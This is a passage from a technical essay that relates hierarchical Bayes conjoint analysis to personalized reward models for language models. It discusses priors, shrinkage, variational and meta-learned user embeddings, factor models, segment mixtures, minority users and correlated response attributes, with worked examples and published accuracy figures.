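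Statisticians call this *separation*, and it is normal in conjoint analysis. With 23 part-worths and ten choices, some set of part-worths will usually reproduce all ten choices, whatever the person chose. Doubling those part-worths makes the model assign those choices even higher probability.

The prior makes large weights improbable, and far from the mean its penalty grows faster than the improvement in fit to the answers. With a prior mean of 0.5 and variance of 1, the most probable weight is 1.45 after five consistent answers and about 2.3 after twenty. Raising the prior variance to 4 also gives about 2.3 after only five answers. When a person's answers never conflict, they determine the direction of the preference, but its estimated strength depends heavily on the prior. This matters little for best-of-N selection with the personal reward alone, but it matters a lot for anything that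 depends on the reward's scale.

### Learning about one attribute from another

So far the prior has only held estimates back. Off the diagonal, Σ lets an answer about one attribute change the estimate for another. Suppose the weights on worked examples and on step-by-step explanations both average 0 with variance 1, and their correlation across people is 0.6. A user's answers give an estimate of 1.5 for worked examples, with error variance 0.5, and she has never seen two responses that differed in their use of steps. The general formula for the second weight is

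E(w_2) = μ_2 + [Σ_21 / (Σ_11 + e)] (ŵ_1 − μ_1)

which gives 0.6/1.5 × 1.5 = 0.6. The variance of that weight falls from 1 to 0.76, so the model has learned something about steps, though not much, without asking.

Allenby and Ginter relied on this in a credit card study published in 1995, which Allenby and colleagues describe in their guide. A regional bank wanted to sell cards outside its home region. Interviewers telephoned 946 of its customers and asked each to make 13 to 17 choices between two cards that differed in only two attributes. There were 14 part-worths to estimate, but no respondent saw all the attributes, so no one's answers alone could have identified all 14.

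On average, respondents penalized a card from an out-of-state bank by 3.6 units of utility. Replacing a high fixed interest rate with a low one added 4.8 units, and replacing a high annual fee with a low one added 4.0. Either incentive more than offsets the average penalty, but the low rate has the larger effect, so an analyst using a pooled model would have recommended it.

People who cared a lot about a low fee tended to mind an out-of-state bank less. The covariance was 8.5, a correlation of about 0.63 (the guide prints 0.80, which doesn't match its own matrix). The covariance between the low rate and the out-of-state bank was only 1.9. The variance of a sum includes twice the covariance, so the combined utility of "low fee, out of state" had a variance of 13.3 + 13.5 + 2 × 8.5 = 43.8, compared with 25.3 for "low rate, out of state". More people therefore strongly liked the low-fee card,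 and more people disliked it. About 7.5% of the distribution had a net utility above 10, a threshold chosen for illustration, with the low fee, compared with 4.5% with the low rate.

Estimates for single respondents were much less precise, so the study could estimate the number of enthusiasts with more confidence than it could identify them. For one customer picked at random, the distributions for several part-worths, including the one for a low annual fee, still centred near zero with a wide spread.

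A reward model with learned features can borrow information in the same way, though the individual covariances lose their meaning because the axes of φ are arbitrary. A developer can always rotate the axes so that Σ is diagonal. A feature then combines tastes that go together, such as those for examples and steps, and one answer changes the estimates of all of them.

### Fewer questions for each person

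Lenk, DeSarbo and colleagues (1996), in *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis*, tested how far borrowing information from other people could shorten a questionnaire. They randomly deleted some of each person's responses from a survey in which people had rated complete product profiles. Ordinary least squares needs more responses than attributes to estimate one person's part-worths, but hierarchical Bayes could estimate them with fewer and still recover the variation between people. Because the responses were ratings rather than choices, the study doesn't show how few choices would be enough.

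They also worked out how to divide a fixed budget between respondents and questions. When everybody gets the same profiles, the best design uses more people and fewer profiles each if tastes vary a lot relative to the noise in the responses. A simple case shows why. Suppose the aim is to estimate the population mean of one weight, recruiting a person costs C, each question costs c, and a single answer measures the weight with error variance e_1. The best number of questions per person is then

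n = √( (e_1/v) × (C/c) )

If recruiting a person costs as much as asking 16 questions, n is 8 when the noise variance is four times the population variance and 4 when the two variances are equal. Once a few answers give a rough estimate of each person's weights, differences between people are the main source of uncertainty, and only recruiting more people will reduce it.

Chatbot data already include many users with few comparisons from each. Such data are well suited to estimating a population prior if enough users answer more than once, because single answers provide little information about how much weights vary between users. Once the prior is known, however, the estimate of one user's weights improves only with that user's own answers.

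Lenk and colleagues assumed that people answer equally well however long the questionnaire is. They thought this assumption was probably false, and that correcting it would strengthen the case for short questionnaires.

### When the prior on Σ decides the answer

In hierarchical Bayes, the amount of shrinkage depends on Σ, which has its own prior. In the earlier example, the woman's own estimate was −1 with an error variance of 2, and her posterior mean was 0 with a population variance of 1. It would be 0.33 with a population variance of 0.25, and −0.5 with a variance of 4. An analyst who misjudges how much the population varies can therefore get the sign of the woman's preference wrong.

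With enough respondents, the prior on Σ hardly matters. Sawtooth Software's manual page *HB Advanced Settings* says that a prior strength of 50 has a big impact with 100 respondents, but that strengths of 5 and 50 give about the same result with 1,000. A simple weighted average shows the same pattern. If the true variance is 4 and the analyst guesses 1 with a strength of 50, the estimate is about (50 × 1 + 100 × 4)/150 = 3.0 with 100 respondents and 3.9 with 1,000.

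But this arithmetic treats everyone's weights as known. In step 3 of the sampler the weights are draws, and for a person with few answers the draws mostly reproduce the Σ from the previous cycle. If the population variance is 1 and each person's own estimate has error variance 2, the variance of those estimates is 3, and 900 such respondents pin down the population variance only about as well as 100 people whose weights were known exactly. A prior strength that is small relative to the number of users may therefore still distort the estimate of Σ when each user has answered only three questions.

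Lenk and Orme (2009) discuss priors for this situation in *The value of informative priors in Bayesian inference with sparse data*. Practitioners mostly set priors by convention. In *What Are the Optimal HB Priors Settings for CBC and MaxDiff Studies?*, Orme and Williams (2016) give 1.0 or 2.0 as the typical prior variance and examine how such settings affected predictions of held-out choices in about 50 commercial data sets.

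The prior's shape matters as well as its strength. *Bayesian estimation of mixed logit models* (Akinc and Vandebroek, 2018) compared several priors for Σ in a large simulation. According to *Pólygamma Data Augmentation to address Non-conjugacy in the Bayesian Estimation* (2019), the simulation showed that a half-t prior recovered the true parameters better than the usual inverse-Wishart. The half-t has a long right tail, so it makes weaker assumptions and leaves large variances plausible.

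### Setting the shrinkage by cross-validation

Another way to choose the amount of shrinkage is to try several amounts and keep the one that predicts best. Evgeniou, Pontil and Toubia (2007), in *A Convex Optimization Approach to Modeling Consumer Heterogeneity in Conjoint Estimation*, built a method on this idea. For choice data it finds the individual weights, a common centre w_0 and a matrix D that minimize

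Σ_u [ −log P(answers of u | w_u) ] + γ Σ_u (w_u − w_0)ᵀ D⁻¹ (w_u − w_0)

The first term is small when the weights fit the answers. The second penalizes each person's weights for departing from the centre, and D, whose diagonal entries must add up to 1, makes the penalty smaller in directions in which people vary a lot. D therefore plays much the same role as Σ, including the borrowing of information between attributes. The number γ sets the overall strength of the penalty. With a single weight, D is 1, and the penalty has the same form as a normal prior with variance 1/(2γ), so γ = 0.5 reproduces the shrinkage toward 0 in the woman's case.

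The analyst chooses γ by holding out some of the answers, fitting the model at each candidate value, and keeping the value that best predicts the held-out answers. Because the problem is convex, any minimum is global, and the analyst doesn't have to judge whether a chain of draws has converged. However, the method doesn't produce a posterior, so each person gets one set of weights with no measure of how uncertain those weights are.

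In simulations and on survey data, Evgeniou and his co-authors found that their method predicted both ratings and choices better overall than standard hierarchical Bayes. Their benchmark used fairly vague priors on the population parameters, as was customary. Both approaches shrink estimates toward a mean in much the same way, so the advantage probably comes more from tuning γ on held-out answers than from convexity. An analyst could tune Σ_0 and n_0 the same way and still get a posterior distribution. This tuning is practical for reward models because their developers already hold out data routinely.

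### Variational user embeddings

Sampling thousands of times for each of a million users would take a lot of computation. *Variational inference* replaces the sampling with optimization. The analyst picks a simple family of distributions, such as normal ones, and adjusts the parameters to find the member closest to the posterior. *Variational Bayesian Inference for Mixed Logit Models* (2019) cites several studies in which this was much faster than sampling for mixed logits, with almost no loss of predictive accuracy.

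Poddar and co-authors brought the idea to reward models in 2024 with *variational preference learning*. A neural network called an encoder reads a user's comparisons and outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution over a hidden vector z. The reward model then scores a response from the prompt, the text and z. Training maximizes

E[ log P(answers | z) ] − β · KL( q(z) ‖ N(0, I) )

where q is the encoder's distribution for the user, and KL measures how far it lies from a standard normal distribution, which is the prior. The encoder takes over step 1 of the sampler. It learns once how to turn answers into a belief and then does so for any new user in a single pass.

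The standard normal prior on z is fixed at mean 0 and variance 1, but the reward model captures information about the population by learning how z maps to preferences. If the weights are w = μ + Lz for a learned μ and matrix L, then w is normally distributed with mean μ and covariance LLᵀ, as in the hierarchical model. Lee, Kweon and colleagues, whose own method comes next, object that this approach infers each user in isolation. The encoding step does treat each user separately, but the encoder and the reward model have both learned from everyone.

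Their other, more serious objection is that training on sparse answers can end in *posterior collapse*, in which the encoder outputs nearly the same distribution for everybody and the reward model ignores z. With shrinkage in hierarchical Bayes, the estimate for someone with two answers stays close to the population mean but moves away as more answers arrive. After a collapse, further answers change nothing, and the reward model treats everyone alike, as a pooled model would.

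### Variational reward factorization

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, return to the form r_u = w_u · φ. An encoder turns each of a user's comparisons into a normal distribution in a 64-dimensional space, with mean m_i and variance s_i² in each dimension. They combine these by precision:

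m_u = Σ (m_i / s_i²) / Σ (1/s_i²), s_u² = 1 / Σ (1/s_i²)

This is the shrinkage formula without the population term. The same space contains K learned reference distributions, one for each reward feature. A user's weight on a feature depends on how close her distribution is to that feature's reference distribution in mean and spread. The weights are positive and sum to 1.

The mixture of the K reference distributions serves as the prior, and a penalty during training discourages user distributions that stray from it. The choice of prior affected accuracy in ablations, which removed one component at a time. On PRISM, a data set in which people from a broad range of backgrounds scored several language models' replies in their own conversations, average accuracy over training users and new users was 61.8% with the mixture prior, 60.8% with no penalty and 60.2% with a standard normal prior. On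 simulated users the figures were 95.3%, 93.3% and 91.7%, in the same order, so in both cases a poorly fitting prior gave lower accuracy than no prior.

How much uncertainty about the user survives is less clear than the title suggests. The encoder does keep a variance for each user, and it falls as comparisons accumulate. But the next step reduces the whole distribution to one set of weights. A second variance then enters the choice probability, through an approximation to the average of σ over a normal distribution:

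P = σ( m_Δ / √(1 + π s_Δ²/8) )

Here m_Δ is the weighted average of the differences between the two responses on the K features, and s_Δ² is the weighted variance of those differences. Suppose one feature favours the first response by 3, another favours the second by 1, and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Then m_Δ is 2, s_Δ² is 3, and the probability drops from 0.88 to 0.80. The drop reflects disagreement between the features, so a long-standing user whose tastes really are mixed in that proportion gets the same reduction as a newcomer whose weights are still uncertain. A newcomer with all her weight on one feature gets no reduction. Because the reduction divides m_Δ by a positive number, it can't change which response is predicted to be preferred, and it can improve accuracy only through its effect on training.

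With few comparisons per person, the method predicted real people's choices slightly better than its competitors did. New PRISM users supplied about ten comparisons each, and the method predicted 61.6% of their other choices, against 60.2% for a pooled model. With one comparison per user, it led the best competing method by 1.9 percentage points, its largest lead. On PersonalLLM, where each simulated user is a random weighting of ten existing reward models, its accuracy for new users in the most diverse setting was 95.1%, against 90.5% for the pooled model.

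In the same simulation, Lee and colleagues ran the method of Shenfeld and colleagues. It scored 94.4% for users in the training data but 81.1% for new users with nine comparisons each, well below the pooled model. The method penalizes the squared size of the weights, which amounts to a normal prior centred on zero. It probably did worse on new users because this prior pulls them toward having no preferences, while nearly everyone in this data set shares most preferences.

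Lee and his co-authors also checked *calibration*, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. On PRISM, the average gap fell from 8.4 percentage points with the pooled model to 2.7 with their method. The gap also shrank on most of their other data, but it was slightly larger on a set of Reddit summaries with 150 training comparisons per person. These figures compare the whole method with a pooled model, so they can't show how much of the improvement comes from the treatment of uncertainty.

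### Meta-learned starting weights

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, drop distributions altogether. Their method, *meta reward modeling*, learns starting weights w_0 from which a small adjustment suits most users. In an inner loop, each user's weights start at w_0 and take one step that makes some of that user's answers more probable:

w_u = w_0 − α ∇L_u(w_0)

where L_u is minus the log probability of those answers and α is the step size. An outer loop tests the adjusted weights on the user's other answers, then changes w_0 and the shared features φ so that the adjustment would have worked better.

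The starting weights stand in for μ, and the short step stands in for Σ. Weights that can move only a little from w_0 stay near it, as they would under a tight prior, and consistent answers can't send them to infinity in one step. But the correspondence is loose. Near its minimum, L_u is roughly (w − ŵ)²/(2e), so a plain gradient step moves the weight a fraction α/e of the way to the user's own estimate. In the shrinkage example, α = 2/3 gives the correct posterior mean, 0, when e is 2. When e falls to 0.5, the same step size moves the weight to −1.5, past the user's own estimate of −1, while the posterior mean is −0.5. Cai and his co-authors use the Adam optimizer, which rescales its steps so that the first has about the same length whether the user has given one answer or ten. With either optimizer, a fixed step doesn't weigh the population against the individual in proportion to the evidence.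 The method also returns only one set of weights per user and doesn't record how well the answers support it.

The outer loop gives more influence to the half of users whose answers the adjusted weights predict worst. This moves w_0 toward people whom an average would serve badly, so the outer loop doesn't estimate the population mean either. Some of these users will have unusual tastes and others will have answered carelessly, and we can't distinguish them by their high loss.

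On PRISM, meta reward modeling predicted 64.9% of new users' choices, averaged over 20 random splits, against 64.2% for a pooled model built on the same text representations. The headline figure of 65.2% uses newer representations that the pooled model didn't have. Cai and colleagues report that accuracy rises as new users supply more examples, and that the lead over other methods is clearest with very few examples. When they trained each user's weights separately instead of learning a common starting point, accuracy fell nearly two points to 63.1%, which is worse than the pooled model with no personalization.

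| Method | What acts as the prior | What it keeps about a user | New PRISM users | Pooled model, same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational preference learning, run by Lee and colleagues | Standard normal distribution over z | A normal distribution over z | 58.8% | 60.2% |
| Variational preference learning, run by Cai and colleagues | Standard normal distribution over z | A normal distribution over z | 64.0% | 64.2% |
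| Variational reward factorization | Learned mixture of normal distributions | A normal distribution, reduced to one set of weights for scoring | 61.6% | 60.2% |
| Meta reward modeling | Learned starting weights and a short step | One set of weights | 64.9% | 64.2% |

The accuracies are comparable only within a study, because the two teams started from different language models and prepared the data differently. Neither team compared its method with an ordinary hierarchical Bayes logit on the same learned features. Meta reward modeling needs only two features, so the logit would have two weights per user and three distinct entries in Σ, a far smaller problem than the one Allenby and Ginter solved in 1995. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the newer methods gain from their particular designs or simply from having a population prior.

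## Segments, mixtures and shared reward features

A normal distribution has one peak, at the mean, so it suits a population in which moderate tastes are the most common. Some populations aren't like that. Suppose 90% of users give worked examples a weight of 1 and the other 10% give them −2. The mean is 0.7 and the variance is 0.81. Fitting a normal distribution to these users will shrink each person's estimated weight toward 0.7, a weight that no user has.

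### What a wrong shape costs

A *finite mixture*, also known as a latent class model, assumes that the population consists of K segments and that everyone in segment k has the same weights w_k. The analyst estimates these weights, and each segment's share α_k of the population, from everybody's answers, without knowing who belongs where. The probability that person u belongs to segment k is then

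p_uk = α_k P(answers of u | w_k) / Σ_j α_j P(answers of u | w_j)

and the estimate of that person's weights is Σ_k p_uk w_k, an average over the segments.

Suppose one user's answers suggest a weight of −2, with an error variance of 1. A single normal prior shrinks this to −0.51. With the two true segments as the prior, the user very probably belongs to the minority, and the estimate is −1.73. But segments can also make the estimate worse for a member of the minority. If the user's answers suggest −0.5, halfway between the segments, they fit both equally well. The finite mixture then depends only on the segment shares and gives 0.7, while the single normal gives 0.16.

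A finite mixture also can't represent anyone outside the range of its segments. If the lowest segment weight is −2 and a user's true weight is −5, the estimate will never fall below −2, however many questions the user answers. With several weights, every estimate lies in the *convex hull* of the segments, the set of all possible averages of their weight vectors.

A *mixture of normals* also lets weights vary within each segment. Each person's estimated weights shrink toward the mean of their segment but can move away from it as their answers accumulate. This flexibility takes a lot of data because each extra normal distribution adds many parameters. With 13 weights, it adds 91 variances and covariances on top of the 13 weights and a share that each extra segment adds in a finite mixture.

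### Two simulations and the single normal

*Hierarchical Bayes Versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models* (Andrews, Ansari and Currim, 2002) compared the two models on 128 simulated data sets with two or three segments each. In each data set, 150 simulated respondents rated 18 or 27 products that varied in six attributes. The root mean square error in the part-worths was 0.30 for the finite mixture and 0.33 for hierarchical Bayes with a single normal distribution, a difference just short of statistical significance. Fitting each respondent separately gave an error of 0.78, and giving everyone the same part-worths gave 1.13.

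That near-tie averages two opposite results. Hierarchical Bayes was more accurate when random error made up 5% of the variance in the ratings, with an error of 0.24 against 0.28 for the finite mixture, but the finite mixture was clearly better when random error made up 35%, at 0.31 against 0.41. The finite mixture also did better with three segments, or with segments far apart.

The design suited finite mixtures in one respect, because people within a segment were nearly alike, with a variance of only 0.05 or 0.10 in each part-worth. A model that gives everyone in a segment the same weights should have an error of about the standard deviation within the segment, here 0.22 or 0.32. The finite mixture's errors were 0.26 and 0.33, so it could improve only slightly without modelling the variation within segments.

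Chen, Iyengar and Iyengar (2017), in *Modeling Multimodal Continuous Heterogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, raised the variance within segments as high as 1.00 and also proposed a two-stage method. The first stage gives each respondent a personal set of weights and a segment centre, and penalizes the distance between every pair of respondents' centres. Because the distance is not squared, the penalty makes many centres coincide exactly, and respondents who share a centre form a segment. The second stage shrinks each person's weights toward their segment's mean. Cross-validation chooses the segmentation and the amount of shrinkage, and a single segment is always among the candidates.

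They tested the method on 56 kinds of simulated ratings data, with 100 respondents in each data set. These are the errors in the part-worths with two segments, 18 ratings per person and the higher of two noise levels:

| Variance within segments | Finite mixture | Single-peaked model | Mixture of normals | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
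| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The finite mixture's error again follows the standard deviation within segments, which reaches 1 in the last row. The single-peaked model does poorly when segments are tight but catches up as they overlap more. The mixture of normals has the right shape in every row, yet it does worst in the first. Chen, Iyengar and Iyengar attribute this to weak shrinkage, because that model's priors are fixed in advance and determine how strongly it shrinks its estimates. Some of their method's advantage therefore comes from tuning the shrinkage rather than from finding segments.

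Andrews and his co-authors concluded that hierarchical Bayes with a single normal is robust even when the population has several segments, while Chen and his co-authors concluded that a single-peaked model is inadequate when the population is fairly discrete. Their data conflict much less than their conclusions. With noisy ratings and tight segments, the single-peaked model did worse than the finite mixture in both studies, by roughly 0.1. Andrews and his colleagues averaged this result with the low-noise data, where the single-peaked model did better. The finite mixture was also the only alternative they tested that both allowed for differences between people and pooled their data, and it has a serious weakness of its own. Chen's 2017 study added an alternative without that weakness. Its single-peaked model was the convex method of Evgeniou, Pontil and Toubia rather than hierarchical Bayes,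 so its figures don't apply directly to the model that most conjoint analysts use.

Simple models did better with choices than with ratings. When each person made 16 choices among four products and the variance within segments was 0.05, the finite mixture's error was 0.36 and the two-stage method's was 0.55. The two-stage method was best or tied for best at recovering part-worths in 31 of 56 choice conditions, compared with 51 of 56 ratings conditions.

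Real respondents seem to vary a good deal within any segment. In surveys about computers, hotels and phone plans, the finite mixture, which assumes that people within a segment are identical, predicted people's top choices least often, at about 59% in each survey. The single-peaked model got 69%, 61% and 62%, so assuming a single peak reduced accuracy by one to three percentage points compared with the best model in each survey.

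### Learned features are factors

Conjoint analysts can estimate a full covariance matrix because they have perhaps a few dozen part-worths. A language model represents a response as an *embedding*, a list of often thousands of numbers. With 4,096 of them, a covariance matrix for people's weights would have 8.4 million distinct entries. Developers instead assume that people differ in only a few directions. Let e(x, y) be the embedding of a prompt and response, B a matrix with k columns that all users share, and z_u a list of k numbers for user u. Then

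w_u = B z_u, and so r_u(x, y) = w_u · e(x, y) = z_u · (Bᵀ e(x, y))

Statisticians call this a *factor model*. The k numbers in Bᵀ e(x, y) are the learned reward features φ, and z_u holds the user's weights on them (w_u in earlier formulas). The covariance of the weights on the embedding is B Cov(z_u) Bᵀ, which has rank at most k, so we need to estimate only k numbers for a new user. If a deeper network computes φ, the same reasoning applies to the reward functions themselves, since each user's reward function is a weighted sum of the same k functions.

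Using fewer factors than attributes limits which preferences the model can represent. Suppose there are two attributes, worked examples and step-by-step explanations, and one factor, B = (1, 0.5). The model assumes that anyone who likes examples also likes steps, half as much. A woman who likes examples but dislikes steps, with weights of (1, −2), doesn't fit this pattern, because 1 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0. If the two attributes vary independently and equally in her comparisons, the best-fitting z_u is zero, and the model will treat her as indifferent however many comparisons she answers.

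Ordinary shrinkage is milder than a factor model. A normal prior with a small but positive variance in her direction also starts by treating her as nearly indifferent, but enough answers will correct the estimate. A factor model sets that variance to exactly zero, so her answers can't move the estimate toward her true weights.

The factor model also shows why the axes of learned features are arbitrary. For any invertible k × k matrix R,

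B z_u = (B R)(R⁻¹ z_u)

so the developer can change the factors and everyone's weights together without changing a single reward. Suppose the two features are detail and warmth, and a man's weights are 2 and 0. Replace the features with (detail + warmth)/√2 and (detail − warmth)/√2, and his weights become 1.41 and 1.41. His rewards are the same, but he no longer looks like someone who cares about only one thing. A label such as "Informal vs. Formal" therefore describes one choice of axes among infinitely many. Some methods require the weights to be positive and add up to 1, which rules out most such changes but not all of them, just as many different triangles can enclose the same cloud of points.

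### Prototypes, bases and reward features

Three recent methods use this structure. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each user as a blend of K prototypes, with positive weights that sum to 1. In one version, each user has an *ideal point* in a learned space, and responses closer to it score higher, so a user can prefer medium-length answers to both short and long ones. In the other version, the prompt and the user's blend together determine a direction in the space, and a response scores higher the more closely it points that way, so the same user can want different things in a tutorial and a condolence note. The prototypes resemble the segments of a finite mixture, but a user can permanently be 60% one prototype and 40% another. In a finite mixture, p_uk represents uncertainty about which segment a person belongs to, and it usually approaches 0 or 1 as answers accumulate.

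Chen, Chen and colleagues tested PAL on summaries of Reddit posts, relabelled so that most users always prefer the longer of two summaries and a minority always prefer the shorter. With two prototypes and ten comparisons from each new user, PAL predicted 91.6% of new users' choices, compared with 55.4% for a language model trained by ordinary DPO on everyone's comparisons. The task is easy because the system only has to learn whether a user likes long or short summaries. On real people's choices between generated images, PAL beat earlier models even with a single prototype. The team suspects that the strict instructions to annotators had removed most of the variety in their answers.

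*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), short for low-rank reward modeling, is simpler still. It takes 4,096-number embeddings from an existing reward model, which it leaves unchanged, and learns one linear map from them to a small set of basis rewards. Each user's weights on the basis rewards are positive and sum to 1. *LoRe* uses cross-validation to set the number of basis rewards, from 2 to 50.

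| Data | Comparisons per new user | Pooled model | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries, real annotators | 50 | 64.3% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM, real users | about 4 | 61.0% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

PersonalLLM suits LoRe unusually well. The simulated users' weights on the ten reward models are positive and sum to 1, as LoRe assumes, so LoRe can represent every user. The PRISM result is harder to explain, because LoRe appears to gain ten percentage points from four binary answers, which have only 16 possible outcomes. The two 2026 studies of PRISM described earlier found gains of only 1.4 and 0.7 points for their own methods, so LoRe's gain needs independent replication.

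Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, put no constraints on the user's weights and train the whole network, a small Gemma language model, along with the features. For a new user, they freeze the features and fit the weights by logistic regression, which is a convex problem. They note that Bose and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues proposed the same architecture at about the same time.

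In one experiment, simulated users either liked or disliked each of 13 hidden properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. With 32 learned features and ten comparisons, the model predicted about 70% of the choices of 500 new users. A second model, which took the features of an ordinary pooled reward model and fitted new weights to each user's answers, did no better than the pooled model itself. Pooled training may discard a feature that half the population likes and half dislikes, because its average weight is near zero, and reweighting can't bring it back. The training data must therefore record who gave each answer.

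The right number of factors is uncertain. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compares methods at their default settings: two prototypes for PAL, eight basis rewards for LoRe and sixteen features for the method of Shenfeld and colleagues. Barreto and colleagues needed at least 32 features for stable accuracy with users whose tastes varied in 13 ways. With more factors, a model can represent more people's preferences, but it has to estimate more numbers for each person from the same few answers.

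### How many raters, how many answers

For a version of PAL with a single linear map in place of the neural network, the PAL team proved a bound on the expected loss for new users. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess over the best possible model of the same form is at most

√((D² + D K²)/N) + √(K/m)

where D is the length of the embedding, N the number of training users and m the number of answers from each user. The second term says that a new user's answers need to grow in proportion to K, not D. The first is the cost of learning what everyone shares. With an embedding of 1,000 numbers, D² is a million, so the bound promises little without millions of training users. It covers the worst case, and the method works with far fewer. But because the comparison is with the best model of the same form, the bound offers no assurance to people whom no blend of K prototypes can describe.

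Barreto and colleagues studied how to divide a budget of answers between raters. For m raters (m now counts people) who give n answers each, the gap between a model's loss on the training data and its loss on the whole population is roughly proportional to

√((V_within/n + V_between)/m)

V_within measures how much the loss varies across one rater's answers, and V_between measures how much the average loss varies across raters. If V_within is four times V_between and the budget is 1,000 answers, the gap is smallest with 1,000 raters giving one answer each. Compared with that, it is 1.7 times as large with 100 raters giving ten answers each and 4.6 times as large with ten raters giving 100 each, and collecting more answers from the same ten raters would hardly reduce it.

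The formula favours one answer per rater, but developers shouldn't go that far, because it only measures how well training data reveal a given model's performance. The data may still contain too little information to find good features. With one binary answer per person, the distribution of weights isn't identified. The formula also ignores the cost of recruiting people, which Lenk and colleagues included when dividing a conjoint budget.

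### People with unusual preferences

Every method so far, except fitting each person alone, uses common preferences to fill gaps in an individual's data. This is most likely to hurt people with rare preferences. The effect is clearest in a pooled model that predicts the population's average choice probability. If 15% of users form a minority, the model's error is 85% of the distance between the two groups' choice probabilities for the minority and 15% for the majority. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li et al., 2024) proves that the minority's error grows as the majority gets larger.

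Personalization should remove this disparity, but Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *PAFO* that it often persists. On PersonalLLM, they defined the minority as the 15% of simulated users whose preferences had the least support among the other users. On a second data set, DSP, they gave each user one of five preference types, three of which were rare, with 5% of users each. The table gives the accuracy for minority and majority users.

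| Method | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| Learned user embeddings | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| User embeddings, minority reweighted | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |
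| Model specialized on the minority | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |

Variational preference learning predicted the choices of the PersonalLLM minority no better than chance. On DSP it was wrong about minority users more than two-thirds of the time, presumably because it gave them the majority's preferences. As the last row shows, a model specialized on minority users predicts their choices well, so erratic answers don't explain these failures.

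*Reweighting* counts minority answers more heavily in training. On DSP this raised the minority's score by three points and lowered the majority's by two. PAFO trains a model on everybody, then makes a specialist for each minority group by training a copy further on that group's data. A single final model learns to reproduce, for each comparison, the reward difference that the relevant group's specialist assigns. PAFO improved on the user embeddings for both groups in both data sets, but it recovered less than half of the specialists' advantage for minorities. It needs group labels only during training, but to supply them the developer has to know who the minorities are, which is easier with simulated users than with real ones.

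There is less evidence about real people, and it is less alarming. *P-GenRM* (2026) sorts PRISM users into groups with between 18 and 930 comparisons each. Accuracy was 65.2% with equal weight for each group and 65.3% with equal weight for each comparison, so small groups fared about as well as large ones. But a small group doesn't necessarily have unusual preferences, and a group average can hide an unusual individual. The potential harm also depends on the data. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *When Personalization Meets Reality* that the majority's vote predicts most individual choices in the Reddit summaries but is wrong more often than right for some PersonalLLM users.

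In marketing the evidence is mostly indirect. In the simulation by Andrews and colleagues, the true part-worths spanned a range of 3.2 on average, the hierarchical Bayes estimates 2.9 and the finite mixture estimates 2.0, so both methods pulled extreme people inward. The team varied the sizes of the segments but averaged the errors over all respondents, so the results don't show how accurate the estimates were for smaller segments. They also tried replacing the normal distribution with a Student t distribution, which shrinks unusual weights less because its heavier tails make them less improbable. The average error hardly changed, at 0.325 against 0.326, but an average over everyone is a poor test of a remedy meant for a few. The two-stage method of 2017 gives a minority its own mean to shrink toward, which helps if the minority is large enough. The method merges segments with too few members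 into the nearest large one, on the grounds that tiny segments have little practical meaning. Marketers can accept that because they design products for many buyers, but a chatbot can adapt its answers to a single user.

None of these remedies helps someone whose tastes lie outside the shared factors. The PAL paper acknowledges that its method won't work for new users outside the convex hull of the prototypes, and suggests learning new prototypes as such users arrive. The developer can also use a standard device from factor analysis and write w_u = B z_u + δ_u, where δ_u is a personal deviation with a tight prior around zero. The estimate for a new user then starts within the shared factors, and the estimate for the woman who likes examples but dislikes steps can move away from them as her answers accumulate.

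## Finding the attributes of a text response

Estimating weights requires a list of features to weight. Conjoint researchers choose these features in advance, but a text response has a length, tone, reading level, layout and many other properties that nobody chose, and these vary together. Longer answers are usually more detailed, and more detailed answers are usually more technical. This is the largest difference between the two fields, and it limits what researchers can learn from a person's choices.

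### When length and detail go together

Suppose a user's utility depends on length and detail, with weights w_L and w_D. Scale both features so that the difference between the two responses in a comparison has variance 1, and let ρ be the correlation between the length difference and the detail difference. If most comparisons are fairly close calls, the error variances of the estimates after n answers are approximately

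Var(w_L + w_D) = (4/n) × 2/(1 + ρ)

Var(w_L − w_D) = (4/n) × 2/(1 − ρ)

With 20 answers and ρ = 0.9, the standard error is 0.46 for the sum and 2.0 for the difference. If the user cares about detail (w_D = 1) and not at all about length (w_L = 0), her answers will show that she likes long, detailed responses but give little evidence of which property she likes. Estimating the difference as precisely as the sum would take 380 answers, 19 times as many, because the two features rarely conflict. If the differences in length and detail between responses are normally distributed, the longer response is the less detailed one in only about one comparison in seven.

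A population prior can't supply the missing evidence. With independent normal priors on the two weights, centred on 0 with variance 1, this user's estimates will average about 0.62 for detail and 0.29 for length. These estimates do little harm if the system only predicts choices between typical responses, because those choices depend mainly on the sum of the two weights. But a system that searches for high-reward responses will pad her answers, because the estimated weight on length is positive.

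### Orthogonal designs and controlled rewriting

In a conjoint survey, the researcher can make ρ zero by using an *orthogonal design*, which shows each level of one attribute equally often with each level of every other. A long zoom then appears on as many cheap cameras as expensive ones. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) explains that this lets the analyst estimate each attribute's effect independently of the others. Many conjoint experiments approximate this design by drawing the levels at random, as *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes. In the example, setting ρ to 0 gives a standard error of 0.63 for both the sum and the difference, which is slightly higher than before for the sum and much lower for the difference.

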